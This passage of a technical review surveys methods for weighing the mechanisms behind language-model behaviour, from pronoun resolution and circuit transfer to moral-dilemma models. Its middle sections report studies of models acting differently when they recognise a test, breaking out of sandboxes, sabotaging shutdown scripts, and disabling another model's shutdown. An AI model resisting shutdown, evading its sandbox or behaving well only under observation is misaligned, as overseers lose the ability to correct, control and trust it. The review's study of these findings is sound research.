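| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 1.00, 0.96 | 21 | 0.48, 0.76 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 11 | 0.94, 0.16 | 72 | 0.80, 0.44 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 11 | 0.80, 0.16 | 41 | 0.34, 0.08 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 16 | 0.98, 0.70 | 61 | 0.68, 0.64 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 23 | 0.98, 0.86 | 49 | 0.80, 0.64 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29 | 0.88, 0.30 | 1 | 0.46, 0.90 |

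The paper reports the changes from removing token heads as +0.40 for Llama and −0.36 for OLMo 2 7B, but the changes calculated from its own accuracies are +0.28 and −0.26.

Removing the same number of random heads instead of the concept heads changed accuracy by at most 0.07, so in several models the result is specific to a few heads. This is good evidence that those heads matter for these prompts, but weaker evidence about binding. In the paper's printed example, the technician's pronoun is "he", which is also the stereotype, so removing a head that carries either the binding or the stereotype would lower accuracy.

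The prompts also seem unusually easy. Llama got all 50 right before the ablation, but in the study's main accuracy test it got only 33% of one-distractor prompts whose answer was "he" right.

Another problem is that the researchers' method of selecting concept heads would miss a head that carried only the link between the technician and "he". Such a head would have the same output whichever sentence came first, so patching it from one order to the other would change nothing and its score would be zero. The heads with high scores must be sensitive to the order of the sentences, which is more typical of recency.

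Trinley and colleagues take the gains in Llama and Qwen as a sign that the routes compete and that removing recency lets the model resolve the pronoun correctly. But in the printed example for this test, the technician's sentence comes second, so "he" is both the most recent pronoun and the right one. If the other prompts are similar, recency would have helped the model, and some other process must explain the gains. Qwen's gain also came from removing one head, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's view that the token route is spread over many heads. As with any ablation, self-repair may hide part of the effect of removing heads.

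### Why the estimates disagree about binding

The subspace search finds binding in all six models, but removing binding from the fitted equation lowers the average similarity by only 0.002. Both results can be checked against the models' ordinary answers.

The distractor always uses a different pronoun from the right answer, so recency is always wrong on prompts with one distractor. Each pronoun is the right answer on about a third of prompts, so a model that used only recency and stereotype would be right at most about a third of the time. All ten models did better. When the gap needed a subject pronoun ("he", "she" or "they"), Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B were right every time.

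Something else in the text must therefore strongly influence those two models, and binding is the obvious candidate. A preference for the first pronoun would give the same answers, because the bound pronoun comes first in these prompts, but the equation doesn't include such a preference. Yet removing binding lowered the similarity by only 0.002 for Qwen 2.5 72B and 0.024 for Gemma 2 27B. So the fitted equation cannot be a good guide to how these models answer ordinary prompts.

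The researchers' choice of layers may explain part of this. For models with 32 to 72 billion parameters, they patched at the last layer where the model still answered with the original pronoun after patching. If g is the pronoun bound in the counterfactual input, the binding term would then have almost no effect to predict, however strongly the model relied on binding in its normal run.

The subspace search could be wrong in the other direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) shows how a swap along learned axes can work through a pathway the model does not normally use. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is 1 when the bound pronoun is "they" and −1 when it is "she", but later layers ignore it. The second is always 0 on ordinary text, but later layers would choose "they" if it rose to 1.

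Copying the whole state (1, 0) over (−1, 0) has no effect on the answer, because the second number stays at 0. But if the learned axis points equally along both numbers, swapping only the value on that axis gives

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

and the model answers "they". The swap has the predicted effect even though the model never uses this pathway for pronouns.

Real cases can be nearly as extreme. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes a direction from Makelov and colleagues' experiments on name completion. Patching along that direction lowered the logit gap by 46.7%, while patching the whole feed-forward block changed it by only 8%. But patching along a direction that Makelov and colleagues had validated also had a larger effect than patching the whole state. A large difference between the two tests is therefore a reason for further checks, but doesn't prove that the pathway is dormant.

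Trinley and colleagues used both kinds of patching but did not compare their effects on the same prompts and layers. That comparison would show whether the binding subspace has an unusually large effect. The comparison alone would not give a weight for binding, because a high interchange intervention accuracy shows that a state can determine the pronoun but does not measure how much it contributes when the model runs normally.

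### Which conclusions hold across the methods

More than one mechanism influences pronoun choice, and the balance differs between models. All three methods support both conclusions, although the fitted equation adds little evidence because a single term fits almost as well as all three. The methods disagree about the balance within each model. In OLMo 2 13B, for example, stereotype has the highest accuracy in the subspace search, but removing recency from the equation worsens the fit slightly more than removing stereotype.

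The transfer tests between datasets are the main evidence for separating recency from binding and stereotype. The head ablations are compatible with this separation, but they do not test binding and stereotype separately, and the equation assumes that all three mechanisms are distinct.

The claim that binding contributes little depends only on the equation, and the accuracy of the larger models contradicts it. Only the ablations support the claims that a few heads carry the concept route, that many carry the token route, and that the two routes compete. The claim that a few heads carry the concept route has good support in some models, although it is uncertain what those heads carry.

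Any weights from this study would apply only to English, where most occupation names do not show gender. *GRUFF* (2026) reports that models are less biased on a German version of the task, because articles and nouns give further cues to the right pronoun. Distractors still reduce the models' accuracy.

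## How the balance changes with the input, the task and the kind of behaviour

A mechanism's weight measured on English pronouns may not hold for German ones, or even for another wording of the same English task. Most research on this compares circuits, which can show whether the same components are enough for two tasks, but not whether each mechanism contributes the same amount to both.

Suppose mechanism A adds 3.2 to the logit gap on one kind of prompt and mechanism B adds 0.8, and these figures are reversed on a second kind. A circuit containing both mechanisms keeps the whole gap on both kinds, even though the balance is reversed. A circuit containing only A keeps 80% of the gap on the first kind and 20% on the second. So if a circuit found on one kind of prompt fails on another, that is some evidence that the balance has changed, but a circuit that works on both doesn't show that the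 balance has stayed the same.

### Variants of one task

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao test transfer on four tasks: completing a name, retrieving an item from a list ("The medicine is in box D…"), adding numbers, and continuing a repeated sequence. They made 32 variants of these tasks, which differ in complexity (e.g. two people or three), syntax (e.g. active or passive) or domain (e.g. names or letters).

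For each variant they built a circuit from the top 5% of connections and scored it on the others:

faithfulness = (circuit's gap − baseline gap) / (full model's gap − baseline gap)

The baseline is the logit gap when every component has its value from a counterfactual input. Transfer failed if a circuit scored lower than the variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise would explain. These are the results for 136 pairs of variants in GPT-2 small and two 2024 models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B:

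| Task | Transfer both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Retrieval from a list | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Retrieval accounts for 101 of the pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task. The seven pairs with no transfer are the best evidence of different mechanisms. They come from name completion in all three models and retrieval in Qwen and Llama.

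One-way transfer is harder to interpret, because the circuit for a harder variant of a task may include everything the easier variant needs. In Llama, for example, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but a circuit for adding two did not work for three.

In Qwen, the circuit for retrieving the first of eight items scored 0.93 on that item and 0.27 on the last, which fits the earlier finding that the influence of position varies along a list. Overlap between circuits predicted transfer poorly. Median overlap was 45% for pairs with no transfer, 55% for one-way transfer and 54% for two-way transfer.

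Rai and colleagues also tested how easily one circuit can mix two mechanisms. They used equal numbers of addition and retrieval prompts to build a single circuit in Llama, which scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on retrieval. Circuits built separately for each task scored 0.92 and 0.60 on their own tasks, but only −0.17 and 0.12 on each other's. Nearly all of the mixed circuit's connections also appeared in at least one of the separate circuits.

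Their remedy, grouping the prompts first, works as follows:

1. Estimate the effect of every connection on each prompt.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total effect.
3. Group prompts that have similar sets.
4. Find a circuit for each group.

In the seven pairs with no transfer, this grouping largely separated the two variants. The resulting circuits clearly divided the variants between them in four of these pairs, while random groups showed a division in two pairs. For the other pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. The researchers also set the number of groups to the number of variants, which someone studying new data would not know. The groups are a useful starting point for estimating separate weights, but they still need testing by intervention.

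### Grammar, facts and reasoning

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) compares behaviours that differ more widely. Five of its tasks concern linguistic form, such as choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet". Five are functional, meaning they use language for something else, such as recalling a capital city or tracking which object is in which box. Some neuroscientists think the human brain handles these two kinds of task in separate regions.

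The researchers looked for a similar division in five models from 2024, with 2 to 8 billion parameters. For each task, they found the smallest circuit that kept at least 85% of the model's performance. They then measured how many connections each pair of circuits shared and how well each circuit performed the other's task:

| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median faithfulness on the other task |
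|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

Faithfulness provides more evidence of a division than overlap, which provides little. When the researchers grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, the five formal tasks formed a separate group. But the sharing within that group is weak, since a circuit for one formal task typically recovered only about a tenth of the model's performance on another.

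Overlap also depends on the size of the circuits. The subject–verb agreement circuit contained 0.71% of the model's connections on average, and the circuit for a task about coloured objects contained 3.00%. Even if the smaller circuit were entirely inside the larger one, their overlap would be only 0.71/3.00, or 24%.

Hanna and colleagues give a further reason to prefer faithfulness. Overlap shows whether a model uses the same connections for two tasks, but not whether it uses them to the same extent. A better measure would weight each connection by its effect, but their gradient method ranks connections more reliably than it estimates the size of their effects. Neither overlap nor faithfulness gives a relative weight.

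Grammar includes different kinds of rules. Some concern filler-gap dependencies, such as the link between "who" and the empty object position after "liked" in "The man knows who the teacher liked". The sentence can end there because "who" is the object of "liked". If "that" replaces "who", the sentence needs another word, such as "her". Other rules concern negative polarity items, which are words such as "any" and "ever" that need a suitable context. "No student liked any" can begin a correct sentence, but "The student liked any" usually cannot.

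Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, patched individual components between minimal pairs of sentences covering seven filler-gap constructions and eight contexts for negative polarity items. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, the same few attention heads in the middle layers mattered across the filler-gap constructions. A control task about capital cities, with a similar distance between the related words, showed a different pattern. For negative polarity items, the important components varied between contexts, possibly because these items depend on meaning as well as syntax.

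The filler-gap constructions share a mechanism, but its weight can differ between them. Embedded questions such as the one above are about 15 times as common as pseudo-clefts ("Who the dancer is listening to is…") in one collection of English text. During training, the patching scores for embedded questions were close to their final level after 4,000 steps. The scores for pseudo-clefts were still below theirs after 10,000, so at that point the mechanism was closer to its final strength in embedded questions.

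Languages also share a model's mechanisms to varying degrees. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, learned an axis for a construction in one language and swapped values along it in another. Across 15 languages, the swap usually had a larger effect than in control tasks, and the effect was larger between languages with similar syntax.

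### Good conduct and recognition of a test

A model may refuse to delete incriminating files because one mechanism responds to the wrongdoing, because another responds to signs of a test, or both. The difference matters because only the first mechanism would still produce a refusal when nothing suggests a test.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes an attempt to separate these influences. The researchers looked for directions in the hidden state that represent tests. Some were sparse autoencoder features, including one for fake or suspicious content. Others came from the contrast between two statements, such as one that the AI is undergoing testing and one that it is talking with a user. They then inhibited one direction at a time:

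new h = h − αv

Here v is the direction and α is the strength of the intervention. They applied it in three tests that gave the model a chance to misbehave:

| Test | Model said it might be a test | Misaligned actions, normally | Misaligned actions, after inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented scenarios (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
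| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Inhibiting ten random features at the same strength caused no misaligned actions in the invented scenarios, which is good evidence that the increase did not come from general damage to the model. But 8–9% was the highest rate for any direction, and most directions gave rates between 0% and 5%. The researchers also chose the strength to make the effects as visible as possible while keeping the model coherent.

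The older Claude Sonnet 4 took misaligned actions in about 11% of the invented scenarios and over 40% of the sabotage prompts. The strongest inhibition therefore removed roughly three-quarters of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over Sonnet 4 in the invented scenarios, but only a small part of it in the sabotage test. Anthropic concludes that the improvement probably comes from several mechanisms, some of which don't depend on recognising a test. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to inhibition, so the balance also seems to have changed during training.

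The result for financial crimes doesn't show that recognition has no weight there, because another mechanism may be enough to prevent the crime.

Outside reviewers disagreed about how much recognition matters. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which tested the model, could not rule out that recognition partly explained the model's low rate of deception. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that recognition was not the main cause, because the model's behaviour also improved in situations it could not distinguish from real use.

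Results from 2026 suggest that the balance depends on the type of misconduct. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that inhibition modestly increased that model's cooperation with misuse and harmful system prompts, but had limited effects in other evaluations. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a similar increase in such cooperation and limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. In earlier audits of Sonnet 4.5, inhibition also made the model more compliant with harmful instructions, but did not lead it to pursue harmful goals of its own. These results may not hold for every later model.

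Anthropic offers two interpretations of the Opus 4.6 result. The model may cooperate with misuse more often in real use than in tests, or checking whether a request is a test may be part of how it detects misuse, and that check would also work in real use. Measuring the same directions on genuine misuse requests could help distinguish the two. If the directions are just as active there, the second, more reassuring interpretation becomes more likely.

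Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reported that the model's internal states could largely distinguish tests from real use, though with only modest effects on behaviour so far. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files outside its restricted test environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. It also said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. These figures alone don't show how much of the improvement depends on that suspicion.

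### Resistance to shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown script while working through maths problems. The obvious explanations are that the models acted to preserve themselves or that they had conflicting instructions. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) tests these explanations by changing the prompt. In each version, the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 trials and counted it as compliant only if it accepted the shutdown immediately:

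| Version | Compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| Same instruction, and shutdown will wipe and replace the model | 100% |
| No advance instruction, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions. Google DeepMind concludes that ambiguous instructions are a simpler explanation than a survival drive, although its results do not rule out a mild preference for self-preservation.

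The results are consistent with two causes both being necessary. Resistance was common when shutdown conflicted with the task and it was unclear which took priority, and it disappeared when the researchers removed either condition. However, both causes are in the prompt. The researchers read Gemini's written reasoning, which mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress, but did not trace a mechanism inside the model.

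The threat to wipe the model could reveal little about self-preservation, because the researchers combined it with an instruction that already produced perfect compliance. Suppose that the threat lowers the logit of complying by 0.5 relative to resisting. If compliance starts at 99.9%, it falls to about 99.8%, or less than one extra case of resistance in 1,000 trials. If it starts at 84%, it falls to 76%. Adding the threat to the version with 84% compliance would have been more informative.

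Clearer instructions did not eliminate resistance to shutdown in Palisade's experiments. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, its original report, used a series of increasingly firm prompts, the last of which gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction". Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that stricter prompts reduced resistance in most cases, but that Grok 4's rate rose from 93% to 97%. Google DeepMind did not test Grok 4, but it tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own setup and found that they worked less well than its own prompts.

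*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026) covers thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. It also found that models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put their instructions, than when it was in the user's message. We can therefore learn little about self-preservation from a single compliance rate.

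One reply to Google DeepMind's post rejects ambiguity as the explanation. It argues that a model that reasons well about its task may resist shutdown without valuing its own survival, because staying on is useful for almost any goal. On this view, an explicit instruction can outweigh the reasoning without removing it. Another commenter sees evidence that models resist shutdown to finish the current task, but not that they develop a general tendency towards self-preservation in training. The first commenter responds that reasoning from the current task becomes dangerous as models pursue longer-term goals.

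This disagreement is partly about what counts as self-preservation. Both sides accept that the task can give a model a reason to resist and that clear instructions can override that reason. The experiments measure how often models follow the instructions, but not how strong the opposing reason is.

An explanation of how models respond to their own shutdown may not apply when another model is at risk. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports a later Google DeepMind finding that self-preservation almost disappeared when prompts did not stress the importance of the goal. It also describes experiments in which Gemini 3 Flash disabled another model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials, after positive interactions with that model. The prompts in these experiments did not stress the goal either, so that emphasis cannot explain the result.

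### Comparing categories fairly

To compare a mechanism's weight between categories, researchers need the same measure for each. Hanna and colleagues measured performance in probabilities for three of their five formal tasks, but in logits for four of the five functional ones. Kumon and Yanaka compared two possible next words for filler-gap sentences, but measured only the probability of "any" or "ever" for negative polarity items. That is reasonable for comparing constructions within each category, but makes the sizes of the scores hard to compare between categories.

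Each category also needs its own baseline. In this invented example, removing the same mechanism has different effects in two categories:

| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal logit gap | 6 | 2 |
| Gap without the mechanism | 4.5 | 1 |
| Baseline gap | 3 | 0 |
| Loss in logits | 1.5 | 1 |
| Loss as a share of the normal gap | 25% | 50% |
| Loss as a share of the gap above baseline | 50% | 50% |

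The baseline is the gap when a counterfactual input replaces all the relevant information. Category 1 has a baseline of 3 because the model prefers the right word even without that information. Only the last row is adjusted for the baseline. Boguraev and colleagues made a related adjustment by comparing each swap's effect in another language with its effect in the original one. Each category also needs its own control intervention, such as Anthropic's random features, because some tasks are easier to disrupt than others.

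The inputs being compared should match in length, vocabulary, number of possible answers and difficulty. In the study of task variants, GPT-2 completed about 99% of simple two-person prompts correctly but only 61% of three-person prompts. A difference between the circuits for the two kinds of prompt could come from the extra person or from the model's lower accuracy.

A researcher has to test the difference between categories of prompt directly. Suppose that inhibiting a direction produces 5 misaligned actions in 50 prompts of one kind and 2 in 50 of another. The rates differ by 6 percentage points, but the standard error of that difference is about 5 points, so the effect could easily be the same for both kinds of prompt.

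## Estimating what drives moral choices from the answers alone

Patching and ablation require access to a model's internal states, which companies rarely give to outside researchers. Psychologists have the same problem with people, and have developed ways to estimate from answers alone how much each of several influences contributes to a moral choice.

The usual test is a sacrificial dilemma, in which the respondent judges whether it is acceptable to harm one person to save several others. Accepting the harm is the utilitarian answer because it leads to the better outcome, while rejecting it is the deontological answer because it follows a rule against harming people.

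A single dilemma cannot separate these two influences. Suppose concern for outcomes adds u to the logit of accepting the harm, and refusal to harm subtracts d. The answer then depends only on u − d. If a model accepts the harm 50% of the time, and 70% of the time after further training, u − d has risen from 0 to 0.85. This could be because u rose, d fell, or both changed.

The same ambiguity arises with people. In dual-process theory, slow, effortful reasoning leads people to accept harming someone to prevent greater harm (a utilitarian answer), while a fast emotional response leads them to reject it (a deontological answer). Patil et al. (2021) point out that the theory treats the two processes as independent, so someone may give a utilitarian answer because they reason more or because the harm upsets them less.

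### Process dissociation

Conway and Gawronski (2013), in *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*, used a method called process dissociation, which adds congruent dilemmas to incongruent ones. In an incongruent dilemma, the harm prevents something worse, so the two influences favour different answers. In a congruent dilemma, a similar harm achieves too little to justify it, so both influences favour rejecting it. Capraro (2019), in *The dual-process approach to human sociality*, gives an example where the threat is a pipe bomb in the incongruent version and a paint bomb in the congruent one.

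Let U be the probability that concern for outcomes determines the answer. If it does not, refusal to harm determines the answer with probability D. If neither does, the person accepts the harm. The probabilities of rejecting it are:

congruent: U + (1 − U)D
incongruent: (1 − U)D

Subtracting the second line from the first gives U, and dividing the second line by 1 − U gives D. If someone rejects the harm in 90% of congruent dilemmas and 50% of incongruent ones, then

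U = 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40
D = 0.50 / 0.60 = 0.83

Refusal to harm seems to be about twice as strong as concern for outcomes. But the equations assume that outcomes prevail whenever both influences are active. If refusal prevails instead, the probabilities are D + (1 − D)U and D, and the same answers give

D = 0.50
U = (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.80

Now concern for outcomes is the stronger influence.

Both versions describe a mixture, in which a single influence determines each answer. A blend is also possible. If the influences add, the logit of rejecting the harm is d + u in congruent dilemmas and d − u in incongruent ones, and the same answers make them equally strong:

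| Assumption | Concern for outcomes | Refusal to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes prevail | U = 0.40 | D = 0.83 |
| Refusal prevails | U = 0.80 | D = 0.50 |
| Influences add as logits | u = 1.10 | d = 1.10 |

All three versions fit perfectly, because each has two parameters to explain two numbers. In both mixtures, outcomes determine 40% of the answers, refusal determines 50%, and neither determines the other 10%. The mixtures differ in how often each influence would determine the answer if the other were absent.

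Experiments provide some evidence about the order. Conway and Gawronski, who assumed that outcomes prevail, found that giving people a demanding second task lowered only U, while a manipulation designed to increase empathy raised only D. If the second task halves U from 0.40 to 0.20 and leaves D at 0.83, the rejection rates become 87% and 67%. Under the assumption that refusal prevails, the same rates would mean that D rose from 0.50 to 0.67 and U fell from 0.80 to 0.60. Assuming that outcomes prevail is simpler because only one parameter has to change. This support is modest, since failing to detect a change in a parameter does not prove that it stayed the same.

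The order in the equations also doesn't represent the order in which the responses occur. *Dual processes and moral conflict* (2017) describes the impulse not to harm others as the fast, intuitive response. That impulse could arise first, and concern for outcomes could still override it.

The method can't estimate D for someone who always gives the utilitarian answer, because U is then 1 and D is 0/0. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, excluded five participants for this reason. They used ten dilemmas of each kind to measure how conversations with a language model changed people's U and D, but did not estimate them for the model itself. A language model could easily be as consistent as those five. Using its probabilities instead of its top answers would usually avoid the division by zero, although D would still be unreliable when U is close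 to 1.

### The CNI model

In these dilemmas, rejecting the harm always means doing nothing, so someone who simply prefers not to act will seem strongly opposed to causing harm. *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* (Gawronski and colleagues, 2017) proposed the CNI model to separate the preference for inaction from the refusal to harm. C is sensitivity to consequences, N is sensitivity to moral norms, and I is a general preference for inaction.

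The model needs dilemmas in which a norm sometimes forbids the action and sometimes requires it. In one dilemma used by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Anger Speaks Louder?*, militants will execute a colleague if you betray him, but a busload of strangers will die if you do not. The norm forbids the action, but its benefits exceed its costs. The table gives the probability of not acting in each type of dilemma, with an example in which C is 0.40, N is 0.50 and I is 0.60:

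| Norm | Result of acting | Probability of not acting | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids action | Benefits exceed costs | (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)I | 0.48 |
| Forbids action | Costs exceed benefits | C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)I | 0.88 |
| Requires action | Benefits exceed costs | (1 − C)(1 − N)I | 0.18 |
| Requires action | Costs exceed benefits | C + (1 − C)(1 − N)I | 0.58 |

Process dissociation uses only dilemmas like those in the top two rows, which would give a U of 0.40 and a D of 0.80. D equals N + (1 − N)I, so it combines respect for the norm with the preference for inaction.

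Unlike process dissociation, the CNI model can fail to fit the data, because it fits three parameters to four numbers. The model predicts that the probability of not acting is higher when costs exceed benefits than when benefits exceed costs, by the same amount (C) whether the norm forbids the action or requires it.

The order still matters, though. If norms prevail over consequences, the same four probabilities fit equally well with an N of 0.30 and a C of 0.57, so consequences now have the larger weight instead of norms.

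Separating the influences can change how we interpret a result. In analyses with the CNI model, people high in psychopathy were less sensitive to norms and more willing to act, but also less sensitive to consequences. Calling their answers utilitarian would therefore be misleading, even if they accept harm more often in ordinary sacrificial dilemmas.

Critics of the model accept in *Consequences, norms, and inaction* that a difference in people's answers could come from sensitivity to the numbers, concern about the norm, or both. But they object that a reluctance to act may be part of the norm itself, since many deontological theories prohibit active killing whatever the consequences. Treating inaction as a separate bias would then underestimate N. They also argue that participants may disagree with the researchers about which outcome is better or what the norm requires, which would look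 like low sensitivity to consequences or norms.

The model's developers reply that the critics misunderstand parts of it, and that traditional dilemmas confound the influences it is designed to separate. But they acknowledge that there were too few dilemmas to fit the model to individuals.

The first objection is mainly about what to call a preference for inaction, so reporting N and I separately lets readers decide. The second is more serious, but researchers can check it by asking participants, or a language model, which outcome is better and what the norm requires. A language model can also answer many more dilemmas than a person can, although sampling its answer to one dilemma a hundred times still gives data on only that dilemma.

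### Moral choices in language models

Few studies have applied either method to language models. One gave language models the CNI dilemmas, but its main results compare ratings between types of dilemma and do not include values for C, N and I. No published study seems to have fitted process dissociation to a language model's answers. Other experiments provide related evidence.

In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the number of lives at stake in moral dilemmas. Six models received each dilemma as text, as an image containing the text, or as their own caption of that image. With text, Llama 3.2 90B's probability of acting was about 0.1 when acting would sacrifice ten people to save one, and 0.6 when it would sacrifice one to save ten. With images, the probability stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 however many lives were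 at stake.

These figures allow a rough process dissociation, since sacrificing ten people to save one is a congruent dilemma and the reverse is incongruent. If the image figures are 0.30 for the congruent dilemmas and 0.35 for the incongruent ones, the estimates are:

| Input | U and D if outcomes prevail | U and D if refusal prevails |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.50 and 0.80 | 0.83 and 0.40 |
| Image | 0.05 and 0.68 | 0.14 and 0.65 |

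Concern for outcomes falls sharply under either assumption, so this conclusion is fairly secure. Refusal to harm weakens under one assumption and strengthens under the other, so these answers do not show which happened.

Yang and colleagues also estimated how much each property of the dilemma influenced the answers. They trained a separate statistical model to predict the answers and used Shapley values to divide its predictions among the properties. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the share attributed to the number of lives fell from about 22% with captions to under 5% with images, while the share attributed to the characters' attributes, such as race and profession, rose from 58% to 95%. They conclude that images amplify demographic bias.

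The shares alone do not show that the characters' influence grew. If it stayed at 58 units while all other influences fell from 42 units to 3, its share would still rise from 58% to 95%. In another of the paper's experiments, models' preferences between groups of people, such as young over old, shrank towards zero with images.

Stating the consequences seems to affect models' decisions less than changing the numbers does. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), models made the same decision with and without a description of the consequences in 73% to 97% of cases. A model may infer unstated consequences from the rest of the dilemma, so consequences could still have a large weight.

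*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025), the study that used CNI dilemmas, tested whether discussion makes models more utilitarian. Six models rated the acceptability of actions from 1 to 7, either alone or after a discussion between two or three copies of the same model. Discussion raised the ratings for dilemmas that involved direct personal harm, such as pushing someone to their death. The log-odds of a higher rating rose by 0.59, so the odds were about 1.8 times as high. Ratings did not change significantly for harm caused indirectly, such as by flipping a switch.

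To explain the shift, Keshmirian and colleagues compared the four types of CNI dilemma. Averaged over the models, the only significant increase was for actions that both the norm and the consequences favoured. They interpret this as greater sensitivity to consequences. But in the CNI model, the probability of acting in such dilemmas is

1 − (1 − C)(1 − N)I

This rises if C rises, if N rises or if I falls, so the increase alone cannot identify the cause.

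The paper's other explanations are also uncertain. Its abstract suggests that groups of models become either less sensitive to norms or more impartial, meaning that they give everyone's welfare equal weight. But in the results for individual models, impartiality rose significantly in none of the six and fell significantly in three. Willingness to harm someone as a means to a good end rose significantly in five. These results are more consistent with a weaker refusal to harm than with greater impartiality.

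Besides norms and consequences, morally irrelevant details can influence moral choices. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) collected 60 irrelevant short texts and images, such as a description of a foul smell or a pleasant picnic. They added the texts to three sets of moral questions and tested four models. In clear-cut cases, unpleasant texts lowered Llama 3.2 3B's average probability of choosing the moral action by more than 30 percentage points.

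Much of that drop seems to come from adding any text at all. Pleasant and neutral texts also lowered Llama's score, and the largest average difference between unpleasant and neutral texts in any model was a little over 10 points. GPT-4.1 was less affected, with no significant change when it judged other people's behaviour. Images had much smaller effects, at most about 1.6 points. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant details did not consistently help, while letting them reason first reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

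Process dissociation would misattribute such an influence. Suppose that a description of a foul smell lowers the rejection rates in the first example from 90% and 50% to 80% and 40%. If outcomes prevail, U is still 0.40 but D falls from 0.83 to 0.67. The smell's effect would look like a weaker refusal to harm, because the equations have no separate parameter for it.

### Stated reasons and choices

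A model's written reasoning might give a more direct estimate of the weights. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave models 640 dilemmas about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should save. Another model sorted the reasons they gave into 16 types, eight consequentialist (based on outcomes) and eight deontological (based on duties or rules). Its labels agreed fairly well with human annotators' labels (F1 score of 0.82 out of 1).

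When the models reasoned before deciding, they gave more deontological reasons but made more utilitarian choices than when they decided first and explained afterwards. The consequentialist share of their reasons exceeded the deontological share by 5 percentage points when they reasoned first, compared with 23 points when they decided first. They were also more likely to save the larger group when they reasoned first, with a score of 0.79 compared with 0.64.

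The way Samway and colleagues classified reasons may be part of the explanation. They count the view that all lives are equal as deontological, but models that gave this reason more often were also more likely to save the larger group. Someone also dies whichever group the car saves, so these dilemmas do not test refusal to harm the way sacrificial dilemmas do. Reasons given before the decision predicted the choices better than reasons given afterwards, but this correlation does not show that the reasons caused the choices.

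### From parameters to mechanisms

U and D describe how answers change between types of dilemma, but they do not show that a model contains two mechanisms. Suppose a single mechanism estimates how bad an action is overall, with some random error, and rejects the action if the estimate is above a threshold. Pointless harm would usually score higher than harm that saves lives, so the model might reject pointless harm 90% of the time and life-saving harm 50% of the time. Process dissociation would still give U = 0.40 and D = 0.83.

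One parameter can also combine several mechanisms. A high D might come from a response to the word "kill", a memorised answer to a famous dilemma and a general tendency to refuse, all together. Keshmirian and colleagues allow for this by defining a mechanism as a pattern in the models' outputs, not as a process inside them.

The parameters are more useful as predictions for experiments inside the model. Suppose that researchers have found a mechanism for refusal to harm and can remove it without affecting anything else. In the example with rejection rates of 90% and 50%, the three versions predict different rates after the removal:

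| Assumption | Congruent dilemmas | Incongruent dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes prevail | 40% | 0% |
| Refusal prevails | 80% | 0% |
| Influences add as logits | 75% | 25% |

Removing the mechanism without affecting others may be difficult, because *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) reports that models use the same attention heads for moral and non-moral judgements. Researchers would also have to check for self-repair, in which other components compensate for the removed one. But if the mechanism is separable, they could use this experiment to choose between three accounts that they cannot tell apart from the original answers.

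## Moral judgement compared with other judgements inside the model

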